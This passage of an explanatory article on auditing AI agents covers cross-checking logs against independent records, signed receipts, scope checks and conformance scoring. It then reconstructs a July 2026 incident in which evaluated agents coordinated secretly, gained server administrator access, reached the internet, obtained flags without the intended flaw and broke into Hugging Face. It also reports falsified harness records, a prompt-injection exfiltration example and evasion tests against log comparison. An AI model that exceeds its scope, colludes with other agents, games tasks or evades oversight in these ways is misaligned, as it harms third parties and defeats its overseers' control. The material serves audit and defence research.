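| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

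Gemini flagged the most altered records, but it was only about twice as likely to flag an altered record as an unaltered one. Claude was more than nine times as likely, so its flags were better evidence of alteration. The absence of a flag from Claude was weak evidence that a record was unaltered. If one record in ten had been altered, a record that Claude did not flag would still have about a 6% chance of being altered.

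The researchers refined the alterations until a model that saw both versions side by side could not reliably pick out the altered one. Cruder changes would presumably be easier to notice, but someone who wanted to deceive an auditor would also be careful.

The readers also overestimated how much of their evidence was corroborated. They had to quote the passages behind their answers and label each one as corroborated or as supported only by the agent's own statements. A program then checked who had written each passage. The three readers called their evidence corroborated 18, 46 and 55 percentage points more often than the program did. Only 16% to 22% of the quoted passages came from anyone other than the agent and its harness.

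### Matching two records in both directions

A second writer is a party outside the audited system's control that keeps its own record of the same actions. For refunds, this could be the payment service. Suppose its record and the harness's log each contain three refunds:

| Order | Payment service | Harness log |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | $40 | $40 |
| Desk | $65 | $45 |
| Chair | $30 | – |
| Table | – | $20 |

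An auditor who only counted the entries would find nothing wrong. One who looked up every entry in the harness log would find no match for the $45 desk refund or the table refund, but would never notice the chair. The auditor also has to start from the payment service's record and look for each entry in the log. If S is the set of entries in the second writer's record and L the set in the log, then

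missing from the log = S − L = {desk $65, chair $30}

added to the log = L − S = {desk $45, table $20}

The desk is in both lists, which suggests that someone or something changed the amount. Matching the records shows only that they disagree, so the auditor still needs a reason to trust the payment service more than the harness.

Dai and colleagues applied this method to coding agents by keeping a second record at two points. A proxy between the harness and the model logged every message, and a monitor logged which programs started and which files changed. The researchers checked these logs and the harness's record against each other, using short rules for each record format and a list of exemptions for text that a harness may legitimately add.

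In the strictest test, all the rules were set before 84 runs with GPT-5.5 on three harnesses. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations: all 19 additions, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. It raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records, though in 15 of them it found real gaps where SWE-agent had dropped the model's calls. If the runs are independent, zero false alarms in 84 records is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%.

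When the researchers compared the 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different run, every one triggered an alarm, so the rules were not simply too loose to detect a mismatch.

In an earlier test, the comparison detected 109 of 115 alterations across five formats, but with only the exemptions chosen in advance, it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. Most of these false alarms came from the last tool result of a run, which the harness records but never sends back to the model. After the researchers added exemptions, only one false alarm remained. Anyone who applies this method to an unfamiliar harness will probably see similar false alarms at first.

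### Getting past the second writer

The researchers also gave a model the rules and the ledger, and asked it to add false items that the comparison would miss. All 65 attempts with new text failed. In the other 35, the model copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, and all of these succeeded because the rules required only that the sentence appear somewhere in the ledger.

In a log of refunds, the same trick could turn one $40 refund into two. The researchers fixed the rules so that each ledger item could match only one item in the record, which stopped all 50 attempts in the second round. The stricter rules raised false alarms on 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness. For refunds, a unique reference number on each entry would be a simpler fix.

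A harness can also give the model the same false information that it writes in its record. In 14 runs, the researchers set a harness to replace any failed test result with a passing one before the model received it, so the ledger of messages also contained the false result. The monitor had separately logged the exit code, a number that a program returns to signal success or failure. The exit code revealed the false result in all 11 runs where a test had actually failed, with no false alarms in 14 comparison runs.

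An exit code doesn't contain the program's output, so the ledger could not reveal a change to the details of a final tool result. The ledger's own hash chain also leaves out the time of each entry, so it would not reveal a change to it. Such a change could affect whether an approval counted as still valid.

The study covered five harnesses and coding tasks of at most seven minutes. It doesn't show how well the method would work on an agent that runs for days or acts mainly through other companies' services.

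### Claims that a log cannot support

Zhao's condition on approvals, described earlier, has two companions that concern completeness and integrity. The coverage corollary applies when the agent could have broken the policy once more without changing any independent record that the auditor reads. No sound rule can then classify the claim of full compliance as supported. For the shop's $100 limit, the proof runs as follows:

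1. Take any history that fits the records. If some refund in it broke the limit, "supported" is the wrong verdict.
2. If every refund complied, imagine a second history with one more refund, for $140, which the harness left out of its log.
3. By assumption, the independent records are the same in both histories, and so is the log. As with the approvals, a sound rule therefore can't return "supported".

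Under the integrity corollary, adding signatures, hash chains and checkpoints to the shop's own entries would not reveal the missing $140 refund. The refund was never among those entries, so every check on them still passes.

Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent sends email. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The firm can't tell whether the fourth email broke the policy until another record, such as the identity of the program that connected to the gateway, shows who sent it.

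Like the condition on approvals, the corollaries are about certainty, so a log can still be useful evidence if the harness that produced it has a long history of complete logs. But someone has to establish that those earlier logs were complete, and SWE-agent's users could not tell from its records that it was dropping calls.

### Shared administrators, bypassed gateways and mistaken receivers

Zhao's model assumes that the audited party may omit actions from its log but never invents them. The modified version of aider did invent actions, since its added paragraph described tests that nobody had run. The corollaries still hold without this assumption because their proofs need only omissions. But a finding that the agent broke a rule becomes less certain if it relies on the agent's own log, because the logged action may never have happened.

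The model also assumes that the audited party can't alter the independent records. That assumption fails if one administrator runs both the harness and the gateway, because that person can delete a refund from both sets of records. In the earlier runs of the *Hearsay* study, the harness and the monitor used the same database account, so a harness could have inserted entries under the monitor's name. None did, and the researchers separated the accounts for the 84 runs with GPT-5.5.

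Even then, the operator of the whole system could have rewritten the ledger. Dai and colleagues therefore retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls from those runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. The provider is a better second writer than the proxy in this respect, because the operator can't change the provider's copies.

Two records that rely on the same equipment can miss the same event, even if everyone is honest. Suppose the harness fails to log 1 refund in 50 and the gateway fails to log 1 in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both miss the same refund about once in 5,000 refunds. If every gateway failure comes from an outage that also stops the harness's logging, both miss 1 refund in 100, and comparing the two records would never reveal those missing refunds.

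A gateway can record only what passes through it. If the agent finds an old key that lets it contact the payment service directly, the gateway's log will be accurate but incomplete. In the 84 runs, the researchers confined each harness to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no other outside connection succeeded. The shop could ask the payment service to accept refund requests only from the gateway, then test whether a direct request fails.

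The receiving service's record can also be wrong by accident, for example if it marks a refund as complete before the customer's bank rejects it. The harness would copy "refund succeeded" from the service's reply, so the two records would agree. The bank's record would show the error. I would generally trust agreement between two records only after finding out where each one got its information.

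### Receipts signed by the receiving service

Investigators often receive an outside party's record from the people they are investigating. A shop, for example, could download its transactions from a payment service, delete a refund and hand over the rest. If the payment service had signed the whole list, checking the signature would reveal the deletion.

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that services sign a receipt for each action. In the proposed system, called Sello, the agent's owner is the person it acts for, and the operator is whoever runs it. For a refund, it would work like this:

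1. The agent presents an authorization token that contains the owner's public encryption key. The token's issuer has signed it, so the agent can't substitute another key.
2. The payment service makes the refund or refuses it.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the outcome, and hashes of the request and the result.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, then signs it with the service's own key.
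5. It publishes the receipt in a public append-only log, which returns a proof of inclusion.
6. The owner later searches the log for receipts linked to the token, checks the proofs and signatures, and decrypts the contents.

Neither the agent nor its operator can forge a receipt without the service's key. Because a receipt can also record a refusal, the owner could learn about attempts that changed nothing. But the receipt contains only a hash of the request, so the owner needs the original request to confirm that the refund was for $40.

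Thieves who steal the service's key could create false receipts and backdate them. Sello therefore dates a receipt by when the public log accepted it, rather than by the time written inside it. The owner rejects any receipt that entered the log after the service cancelled the key. False receipts that the thieves published before then would still pass.

A set of valid receipts may also be incomplete. If twenty exist and the log returns ten, all ten will pass every check. Figuera suggests that the log could sign a statement that its list is complete, the owner could download the entire log, or services could publish to several logs. The first version of Sello guarantees none of these. It also can't reveal an action at a service that issues no receipts. A service that cooperates with a dishonest operator can sign a false receipt.

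The practical obstacle is that services have little reason to take part. Figuera's May 2026 paper reports zero adoption. Until this changes, an investigator can get much of the benefit by requesting the transaction record from the payment service.

### Receipts from the agent's own side

An operator can produce receipts on its own. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) describes a wrapper around an agent's tools that hashes the arguments and result of each call. A local verifier then signs a receipt containing the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. This receipt has nearly the same contents as a Sello receipt, but the signing key is on the operator's side.

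Gupta writes that "an agent cannot perform an undetected operation" because every valid call goes through the wrapper. The claim holds only if the agent has no other route to its tools, and the wrapper does not protect against an operator who controls the verifier.

An agent's answer may cite a real source and come with a real log, but the log may belong to another run or the source may not go with the claim. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes receipts that use hashes to tie each claim to the cited passage, the version of the source and the steps of the run that produced the claim. In tests, the checks detected 1,275 of 1,280 substitutions, such as moving evidence from one run to another. The design assumes that the software running the agent and writing its log is trustworthy. If that software records a false tool result, the receipt will still tie the claim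 to that result.

| | Receipt from the agent's side | Receipt from the receiving service |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it can cover | Any call through the harness, including changes to local files | Calls to services that issue receipts |
| Can the operator forge it? | Yes, if the operator controls the signing key or the log | Only with the service's key or cooperation |
| Who has to take part | The operator | Every service that the agent uses |

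The shop could sensibly use both its own receipts, to protect the log against later edits, and the payment service's receipts, to check whether the log records the refunds correctly.

### What these checks cost

The published figures measure different things, so they don't show which method is cheapest:

| Method | Measured cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis, the gateway that Nian and colleagues describe | Median of 8.3 ms per call; 23.1 ms at the 99th percentile | The whole check before a tool call, including a network round trip and the policy decision |
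| Sello | 0.45 ms to create a receipt, 0.28 ms to verify one; 467 bytes each | Cryptography on a laptop, without the time to reach a public log |
| Hu and colleagues' receipts | 0.19 ms to write, 0.47 ms to verify and 1.31 ms to recheck later, per run | Checks on the stored record; repeating the run itself took 16.88 seconds |
| The *Hearsay* ledger | 1.08 times the size of the harness records; 2.78 times as the researchers stored it | Storage |

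The 8.3 ms in *Auditable Agents* therefore includes more than hashing and signing. Gupta reports a slowdown of less than 6.5%, but there is reason for caution about that evaluation, because the false-alarm rate is below 7% in the text and 9% in the results table.

Storage is a more serious concern than these short delays, because a second ledger as large as the first also holds a second copy of customers' messages and addresses. Zhao recommends that a second writer keep only the fields the decision rule needs. For a check of the shop's $100 limit, the payment service would need to record little more than a reference number, an amount, a time and the agent's identity.

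## Comparing the executed action with the authorized scope

Once an auditor knows which records to trust, they can check whether the agent did only what it had permission to do. For a single refund, they can compare the permission granted with the payment service's entry. To assess a whole month, the auditor needs to set the procedure before reading the records, because someone who chooses it afterward can make almost any month look good or bad.

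### A procedure in seven steps

1. Fix the question. Write down the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, and the rule for reaching a verdict.
2. Collect the records, and note who wrote and who exported each one.
3. Convert them to one format, with the same time zone, currency and names for operations.
4. Join the entries that describe the same action, using a correlation identifier (a reference that every system attaches to its own entry), the arguments and the time.
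5. Match in both directions, from actions to permissions and the agent's log, and from those back to actions.
6. Decide, using the rule from the first step.
7. Name the missing evidence behind any question that remains open.

Making a claim auditable often changes it. Zhao calls a claim auditable only if it specifies the policy and version, the actions and period, the decision rule, and records that the auditor can obtain from named writers. "Our agent is safe" and "A person approves every external email" both fail this test, but a firm could rewrite the second to cover every email with an attachment that its agent sent to an external address in March 2026, under version 3 of its email policy. The new version is narrower because it leaves out emails without attachments. The auditor should therefore publish both versions, or readers may think that the verdict covers the broader one.

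Converting records can lose information. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which a series of summaries kept an insurance applicant's earlier $180,000 loss but dropped the note that it was still under investigation. The remaining text was true, but an underwriter would read the figure differently without the note. The converted entries should therefore link to the originals.

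Joining entries is simple when each has an identifier. Without one, the auditor has to match them by arguments and times, which can't always distinguish two $40 refunds to the same card a minute apart. The auditor should mark such a join as uncertain so that nobody treats it as established when reaching a verdict later.

### Executed and authorized actions as sets

Let E be the set of actions that the agent executed during the period, and A the set of actions within its authorized scope. Comparing them gives three groups:

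| Group | Meaning | Example | Usual finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| E ∩ A | Executed and authorized | A $40 refund under a $100 limit | Complies |
| E − A | Executed but not authorized | A $140 refund under the same limit | Violation |
| A − E | Authorized but not executed | A permitted refund that the agent never made | Usually no violation |

The agent complied if E − A is empty, or in other words if E ⊆ A.

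The last group is usually harmless because a permission allows actions without requiring them. A rule that allows refunds of up to $100 on late orders covers thousands of possible refunds that nobody has requested. An omission is a violation only if there was a duty to act, such as the shop's duty to refund the lamp by Friday. The auditor then needs a third set, D, of required actions, and D − E contains the omissions that are violations.

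Unused permissions are still worth checking, because the agent may have tried to make an approved refund and failed, or made it without leaving a record. If the agent never uses most of its scope, the shop has probably granted it more than it needs.

A is often defined by a rule, so the auditor tests whether each executed action satisfies the rule instead of listing everything it permits. If a grant can be used only once, the auditor must also match it to only one action.

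### Three verdicts and five states of evidence

For a claim that every action in scope met a policy, Zhao uses three verdicts:

- Contradicted: the records establish that at least one action in scope broke the policy.
- Supported: the records captured every action in scope, and each one complied.
- Undecidable: the records establish neither.

A single action can likewise comply, violate the policy or be undecidable.

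Zhao applies these verdicts to the firm with the rewritten claim about March. The firm's agent can read one folder of documents, summarize them and email them. The firm's policy requires a grant that names each attachment's recipient and hash, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. The agent writes one log, the authorization server records grants, and the mail gateway records deliveries. Zhao constructed all the records for teaching and ran no agent.

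| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's configuration, with an approval step and no limit on recipients | The March claim is undecidable |
| B | For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient and attachment hash, and the server recorded a person's approval | This email complies |
| C | A second email has a confirmation in the chat interface, but the server's complete log has no grant for it | This email violates the policy, and the March claim is contradicted |
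| D | A third email's entry names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is lost | This email is undecidable |
| E | The gateway recorded four emails, and the agent's signed log has three | The fourth email is undecidable |

In State A, the auditor can establish what the agent was able to do but not what it did. The configuration still shows a weakness, because the agent could email anyone even though its task involved only one outside lawyer.

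In State B, the server recorded the approval at 10:02:11 on 4 March, the agent logged the email at 10:02:14 and the gateway delivered it at 10:02:15. The approval came first, and the gateway's own hash confirms that the agent sent the approved file. The March claim as a whole is still undecidable because the auditor must also match every other delivery. The claim would be supported if the gateway's log were complete and every delivery matched like this, but none of the five states meets both conditions.

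The email in State C went to a press address two days later. The user's click doesn't count as a grant, and the server had no grant that covered the email. To rely on this, the auditor needs a server log that is complete for the whole period in which someone could have issued one. That period may start before March, since a person could have approved a batch in February. The verdict doesn't rule out that the user wanted to send the email.

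In State D, the auditor again can't find a grant, but the server lost an hour of its log in a storage migration, so a grant may have existed. Zhao considers it an error to report a policy violation here and treats the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

State E is the case of the extra email from the previous section. The server has no grant for it either, but the claim covers only emails the agent sent, and the auditor still can't tell who sent this one.

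State C alone contradicts the March claim, whatever the auditor later learns about the other emails. Zhao has not tested the method on real records, so nobody has measured how often it would lead auditors to the right verdict.

### Why one exception can outweigh many matches

The auditor never has E and A themselves, only a record of executed actions, E′, and a record of permissions, A′. Suppose one action is in E′ but not in A′. It really was unauthorized if two conditions hold:

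- The action happened, and the agent was the one that did it.
- The record of permissions is complete, so that A ⊆ A′.

Now suppose that every recorded action matches a recorded permission, so that E′ ⊆ A′. To conclude that the agent complied, the auditor needs two different conditions:

- The record of actions is complete, so that E ⊆ E′.
- The recorded permissions are genuine, so that A′ ⊆ A.

Then E ⊆ E′ ⊆ A′ ⊆ A, and every executed action was authorized.

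To show that an agent exceeded its authorized scope, a reviewer therefore needs a complete record of its permissions and one reliable entry about an action outside them. Showing that the agent stayed within scope requires a complete record of its actions. As the previous section explained, the agent's own log can't establish that the record is complete, even if 1,000 of the emails it lists match permissions the agent was given.

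The conditions also explain the difference between States C and D. The permission record was complete in State C but incomplete in State D. In State E, the auditor couldn't establish that the agent had acted.

A claim containing "every" is also very strict, since one missing grant among 10,000 emails contradicts it, just as 500 would. Financial auditors often consider whether an error is large enough to matter, but Zhao's method leaves this out. An audit report should therefore give the number and seriousness of the exceptions alongside the verdict. A firm that expects occasional mistakes could claim that 99.9% of its emails complied, but it would still need a complete count of emails.

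### Limits on sequences and totals

So far, the auditor has tested each action separately. Suppose an agent may pay at most $500 at a time and $1,000 in total per day, and it makes three payments of $400:

| Payment | Amount | Within the $500 limit? | Total so far | Within the $1,000 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 | Yes | $400 | Yes |
| 2 | $400 | Yes | $800 | Yes |
| 3 | $400 | Yes | $1,200 | No |

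Each of the three payments passes the first test, but the day's payments together fail the second. For rules like the second, A has to contain permitted sequences of actions instead of single actions. The third payment exceeded the limit only because it came last, so the finding should describe the whole sequence as well as that payment.

*Sapien* (2026) illustrates the same need with the instruction "refund the person who sent me money last week". Neither a list of permitted tools nor fixed limits on their arguments can express the scope of this instruction. The policy must make the agent list last week's transactions first, then let it pay only a sender and an amount that appear in that list.

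Kurady and colleagues describe a check that happens too early. An insurer must refer any applicant with more than $250,000 in recent losses to a manager. The first document shows $210,000, so the software sends the application for an automatic quote. A later document adds $75,000, which brings the total to $285,000, but the software does not repeat the check. Improving the check's accuracy would not help, because the check was correct and the software has to repeat it on the final figure.

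Running every check at the end works when there is only one quantity to check. But if losses, premiums and total exposure become final at different stages, a single check late enough to cover all of them would come after some of the decisions that depend on them. The three payments need a different fix because the software may not check the total at all, in which case someone has to add that check.

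The auditor also needs to know whether to calculate totals per account or per customer. A customer with two accounts could have a total of $800 for each account and $1,600 overall.

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) examines another problem, caused by simultaneous requests. Suppose the first $400 payment has gone through and two more requests arrive together. For each one, the software reads a total of $400, calculates a new total of $800 and approves the payment. Both payments go through, bringing the total to $1,200. The payment service can prevent this by checking the limit and reserving the money in one database transaction. An auditor should recalculate the total from the payments themselves, because the calculation in each of the three decisions is correct on its own.

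Some forbidden sequences, like the emailed customer list mentioned earlier, have no total. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and recipient are permitted and the file name looks ordinary, but the email would contain the raw data that the user had prohibited.

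To detect this, their monitor gives each new file the ancestry of everything that went into it. The file's ancestry includes the raw invoices, which is a warning sign, but a legitimate file of totals would have the same ancestry, so the monitor also has to check how the agent transformed the data. In tests, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. Blocking the actions it flagged reduced the rate of unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

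Hossain and colleagues also tested whether people could find such violations. They showed 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who received an ordinary approval prompt approved 55.0% of the violating requests. Those who received the instructions and a complete chronological log approved 32.5%. A third group received the same facts as the second, with the relevant events linked to a statement of what the action would do, and approved 24.2%.

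The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance, since the adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points and its 95% interval included zero. But people who had every relevant fact still approved about a third of the violations. This is a good reason to have software add up the totals and trace the files before a person reads the log.

### Conformance checking

People who study business processes have developed a more general way to compare a sequence of actions with a permitted one, called conformance checking. According to *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025), it uses an event log and a model of the intended process to identify where and how each run departs from the model. The leading technique, according to *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026), is alignment, which pairs the steps in a log with those in a permitted run.

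Suppose the shop requires five steps for a refund: look up the order, check the delivery date, get approval, make the refund and email the customer. In one run, the log has no approval. The alignment is:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Look up | Check date | – | Refund | Email |
| Permitted process | Look up | Check date | Approve | Refund | Email |

A gap in the top row means that the log lacks a required step. A gap in the bottom row would mean that it contains a step the process doesn't permit. In the standard version that van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen describe in *Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis*, a matching pair costs nothing and each gap costs 1. Software searches for the cheapest alignment and converts its cost into a fitness score between 0 and 1:

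fitness = 1 − total cost / (logged steps + number of runs × steps in the shortest permitted run)

For the run without an approval, this is 1 − 1/(4 + 5) = 0.89. Other runs would score as follows:

| Run | Deviations | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| All five steps | 0 | 1.00 |
| No email to the customer | 1 | 1 − 1/9 = 0.89 |
| No approval | 1 | 1 − 1/9 = 0.89 |
| Two refunds instead of one | 1 | 1 − 1/11 = 0.91 |

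Omitting a courtesy email and paying without approval receive the same score. Paying twice scores slightly better than either because the extra step makes the log longer.

The problem gets worse over many runs. If 999 runs are perfect and one lacks an approval, the fitness of the whole log is 1 − 1/9,999, or 0.9999. In an example from van der Aalst and colleagues, only 455 of 1,391 reimbursement cases followed a model completely, but the fitness was 0.8. The total penalty for deviations was 2,884 out of a possible 14,494, because even the cases that departed from the model shared many of its steps.

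The article suggests weighting serious deviations more heavily. If approval has a weight of 10 and every other step a weight of 1, the score for the run without an approval falls from 0.89 to 0.44, but the log of 1,000 runs still scores 0.9996. An average can't reliably reveal a rare, serious breach. The auditor should therefore list every unapproved payment separately and use the score only to describe how orderly the work was overall.

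An overly permissive policy can also produce a perfect score. Another model in the same example had a fitness of 1 but would have allowed someone to decide the same request five times in a row. Van der Aalst and colleagues also measure precision, which compares what a model permits with what the log contains. Precision was 0.41 for this model and 0.97 for a stricter one that also fitted every case. An auditor who finds perfect compliance should check how much the policy prohibited.

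The alignment with the fewest mismatches isn't always the true explanation. If the approval appears before the date check in the log, the approval may have come too early or the check too late, and both explanations involve two mismatches. A missing approval may mean that nobody approved the refund or that nobody recorded the approval. The alignment shows where the discrepancy is, and the authorization server's log may show which explanation is right.

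Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, apply conformance checking to AI agents. They write rules such as "a search must come before the answer", give each a weight and subtract the share of the weight that belongs to broken rules from 1. Two of the seven models they tested had these results:

| Model | Compliance score | Share of overall-order checks met | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
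| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 62.2% | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 15.3% | 94.4% |

Judged only by their answers, both models appeared to do well. But Qwen3.5-397B failed more than a third of the checks on the overall order of its steps, and even its compliance score did not show this. The tasks used artificial tools that did simple arithmetic, so these rates may not apply to refunds or email.

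Some rules also can't be judged while the agent is still working. If every refund must eventually lead to an email, the agent can send that email at any point before the run ends. Elkoussy and Perez therefore check such rules after the run ends. A shop whose agent runs continuously would need to add a deadline, such as one hour after the refund.

### Rules that need judgement

Suppose the email policy also includes the rule "disclose nothing identifying". A program can search an attachment for names and account numbers, but it may miss a phrase like "the only dentist in the village". Zhao treats compliance with rules about meaning as something the records cannot establish. *Sapien* gives the related example of whether an email faithfully summarizes a document.

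Software can check part of a policy even when the rest needs human judgment, as Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) showed in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*. They studied HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which lets a hospital send a dead patient's information to the police if it believes the death was suspicious. A log can show that the hospital sent the information, but a person has to judge what the hospital believed. Their method treats each condition as true, false or unknown. It checks as much of the policy as it can and returns the rest as a "residual policy", which someone can check when more information arrives.

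For an email that must go to an approved recipient and disclose nothing identifying, this could work as follows:

1. If the recipient isn't approved, the email violates the policy, and nobody has to judge the attachment.
2. If the recipient is approved, the remaining question is whether the attachment identifies anyone.
3. If the recipient's status is unknown, both questions remain.

Garg and colleagues estimated that software could settle every condition in 17 of HIPAA's 84 clauses about sending information, and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. People would have more to do in the other 43, about half the total. Separating the conditions software can settle from those people must settle therefore saves a lot of work, though a program can't apply the whole law.

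An AI model could answer the remaining questions, but Kurady and colleagues warn that a model similar to the agent may make the same mistake. The auditor should record who or what made each judgement and which written guidance it followed. If two careful reviewers disagree and the guidance doesn't resolve the disagreement, the verdict is again "undecidable". The firm also has to keep the attachment, because nobody can judge its meaning from a hash.

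### Who should bear the uncertainty

Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't show whether an action was authorized, and whether such a gap should ever count as a violation. The answer seems to depend partly on whether the action has already happened.

Refusing an action before it runs is often the safer choice. When Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor as a gate, they blocked actions if the evidence was incomplete as well as if it showed a violation. A person can usually supply the missing evidence for a legitimate action and let it proceed, though a delay could be harmful in an emergency.

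Finding a violation after the action means accusing someone of something that may not have happened. In State D, a person may have properly approved the email before the server lost its log. It would be unfair to blame that person for the loss of a record they had no power to protect.

But if a missing record never has consequences, a dishonest operator has a reason to delete it. Suppose an unauthorized email costs the firm a $10,000 penalty and a missing log costs $1,000. A firm that knows it sent such an email saves $9,000 by deleting the log. Raising the penalty for a missing log to $10,000 removes the incentive, but it also punishes a firm whose storage failed as harshly as one that hid a violation.

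It is probably fairest to treat the verdict on the action as undecidable and make whoever controlled the record bear the practical consequences. They could have to pay for recovering the evidence, answer for the record-keeping failure and stop advertising the claim as supported. The judge in the Key Largo case did something similar when she ordered Tesla to pay for retrieving the data, although she did not find that it had withheld the data intentionally.

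A firm and its customers can also agree on a stricter rule in advance. Their policy could require the firm to produce a grant for every external email for two years, and treat any email without one as a breach. Losing the log in State D would then breach the policy even if a person had approved the email, because the firm had promised to keep the proof.

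## Reconstructing the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators had far more to examine than the firm in Zhao's example, which had one agent, three logs and four emails. To find out what the agents had done, the investigators had to work through more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long.

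OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages on an internal server. They posted over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research. OpenAI let them examine its evidence and published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as theirs.

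### What the evaluation allowed

In each task, an agent received a program with a known flaw and had to retrieve a "flag", data that would prove the attack had worked. The instructions made clear that the agent should use only the specified flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, though they could install software packages through the internal server.

| Limit | What OpenAI allowed or intended | What agents did |
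|---|---|---|
| Target | Attack the assigned program | Ran code on 41 workers (units of Hugging Face's data-processing system) and downloaded four private code repositories |
| Method | Use the specified flaw | Worked out flags without using the flaw |
| Network | Install packages through the internal server | Reached the public internet |
| Contact | Work separately | Exchanged messages and divided up work |

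The intrusion into Hugging Face was outside the authorized scope because the task covered only the assigned program. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had authorized the target server but not Hugging Face's systems. The intrusion would have been out of scope even if no agent had noticed, because the instructions determined the scope.

It is less clear that the agents broke a stated rule by posting messages. OpenAI wanted them to work separately, but the permissions they needed to install packages also let them post messages. An auditor would need the full instructions to tell whether the messages broke a rule or only went against OpenAI's intentions.

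The agents also asked each other for approval, using words such as GO, HOLD and VETO. One agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. Another refused, and the first appears to have complied. These exchanges help explain what the agents did, but no agent had the authority to approve an action outside the evaluation.

### Who wrote the evidence

| Record | Who wrote it | What it helps to establish | Main weakness |
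|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,300 agent transcripts | OpenAI's evaluation software, including text the models produced | Which agents took part, what they tried and what reasons they gave | Missing parts, false entries and no times for individual actions |
| Message board | The agents, on a server that OpenAI ran | How many messages they sent and how they divided up the work | Agents gained administrator access to the server before OpenAI copied the board |
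| Infrastructure logs and alerts | OpenAI's servers and monitoring tools | When OpenAI detected unusual activity and which accounts agents had created | The outside investigators had no direct access |
| Hugging Face's records | Hugging Face, partly from logs the agents left elsewhere | What happened in its systems and which credentials it had replaced | They did not at first identify the model |

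The number of messages comes from the board, but the figure of about 700 attackers comes from an AI model's classification of the transcripts. The figures of 41 workers and four repositories come from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the extent of the compromise, which was outside their agreed scope. They relied on the two companies for some technical details of the attack.

Hugging Face had no part in running the agents, but its timeline of the intrusion relies on records from the attacker's side. The timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions that the company reconstructed from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. That figure includes only recovered actions, so the true total could be higher.

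The infrastructure records helped OpenAI distinguish the agents' actions from their effects. For example, OpenAI confirmed that agents had replaced a trusted file on the internal server with one they controlled, but found no evidence that any other job had run the file. The conclusion that the substitution had no further effect depends on how complete OpenAI's logs were.

### How the two companies matched their records

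Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The company had concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible but did not know which model the system used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI's report describes how the connection emerged:

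1. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity linked to an ExploitGym run. Nothing yet connected it with Hugging Face.
2. Investigators traced some of the activity to an account on an outside storage service, where the agents had been keeping files.
3. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted the company.
4. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response.
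5. Hugging Face had also come across the name of OpenAI's internal server and the same storage account in its investigation.

The credentials, the server name and the storage account worked as correlation identifiers, although nobody had created them for that purpose. Any one of them might have had an innocent explanation, but together they are strong evidence that both companies were investigating the same intrusion. This evidence also doesn't depend on the agents' own reports of what they did.

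OpenAI had received warnings before the intrusion. On 27 June, an alert led its staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the internal server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, agents overloaded the server, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access. OpenAI replaced the server, added restrictions and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, a day before the new message board appeared.

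Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In its own report, OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It adds that the significance of the agents' messages was not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for incident response.

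### What was missing from the transcripts

Wijk and colleagues first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the investigators' third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board. It gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had.

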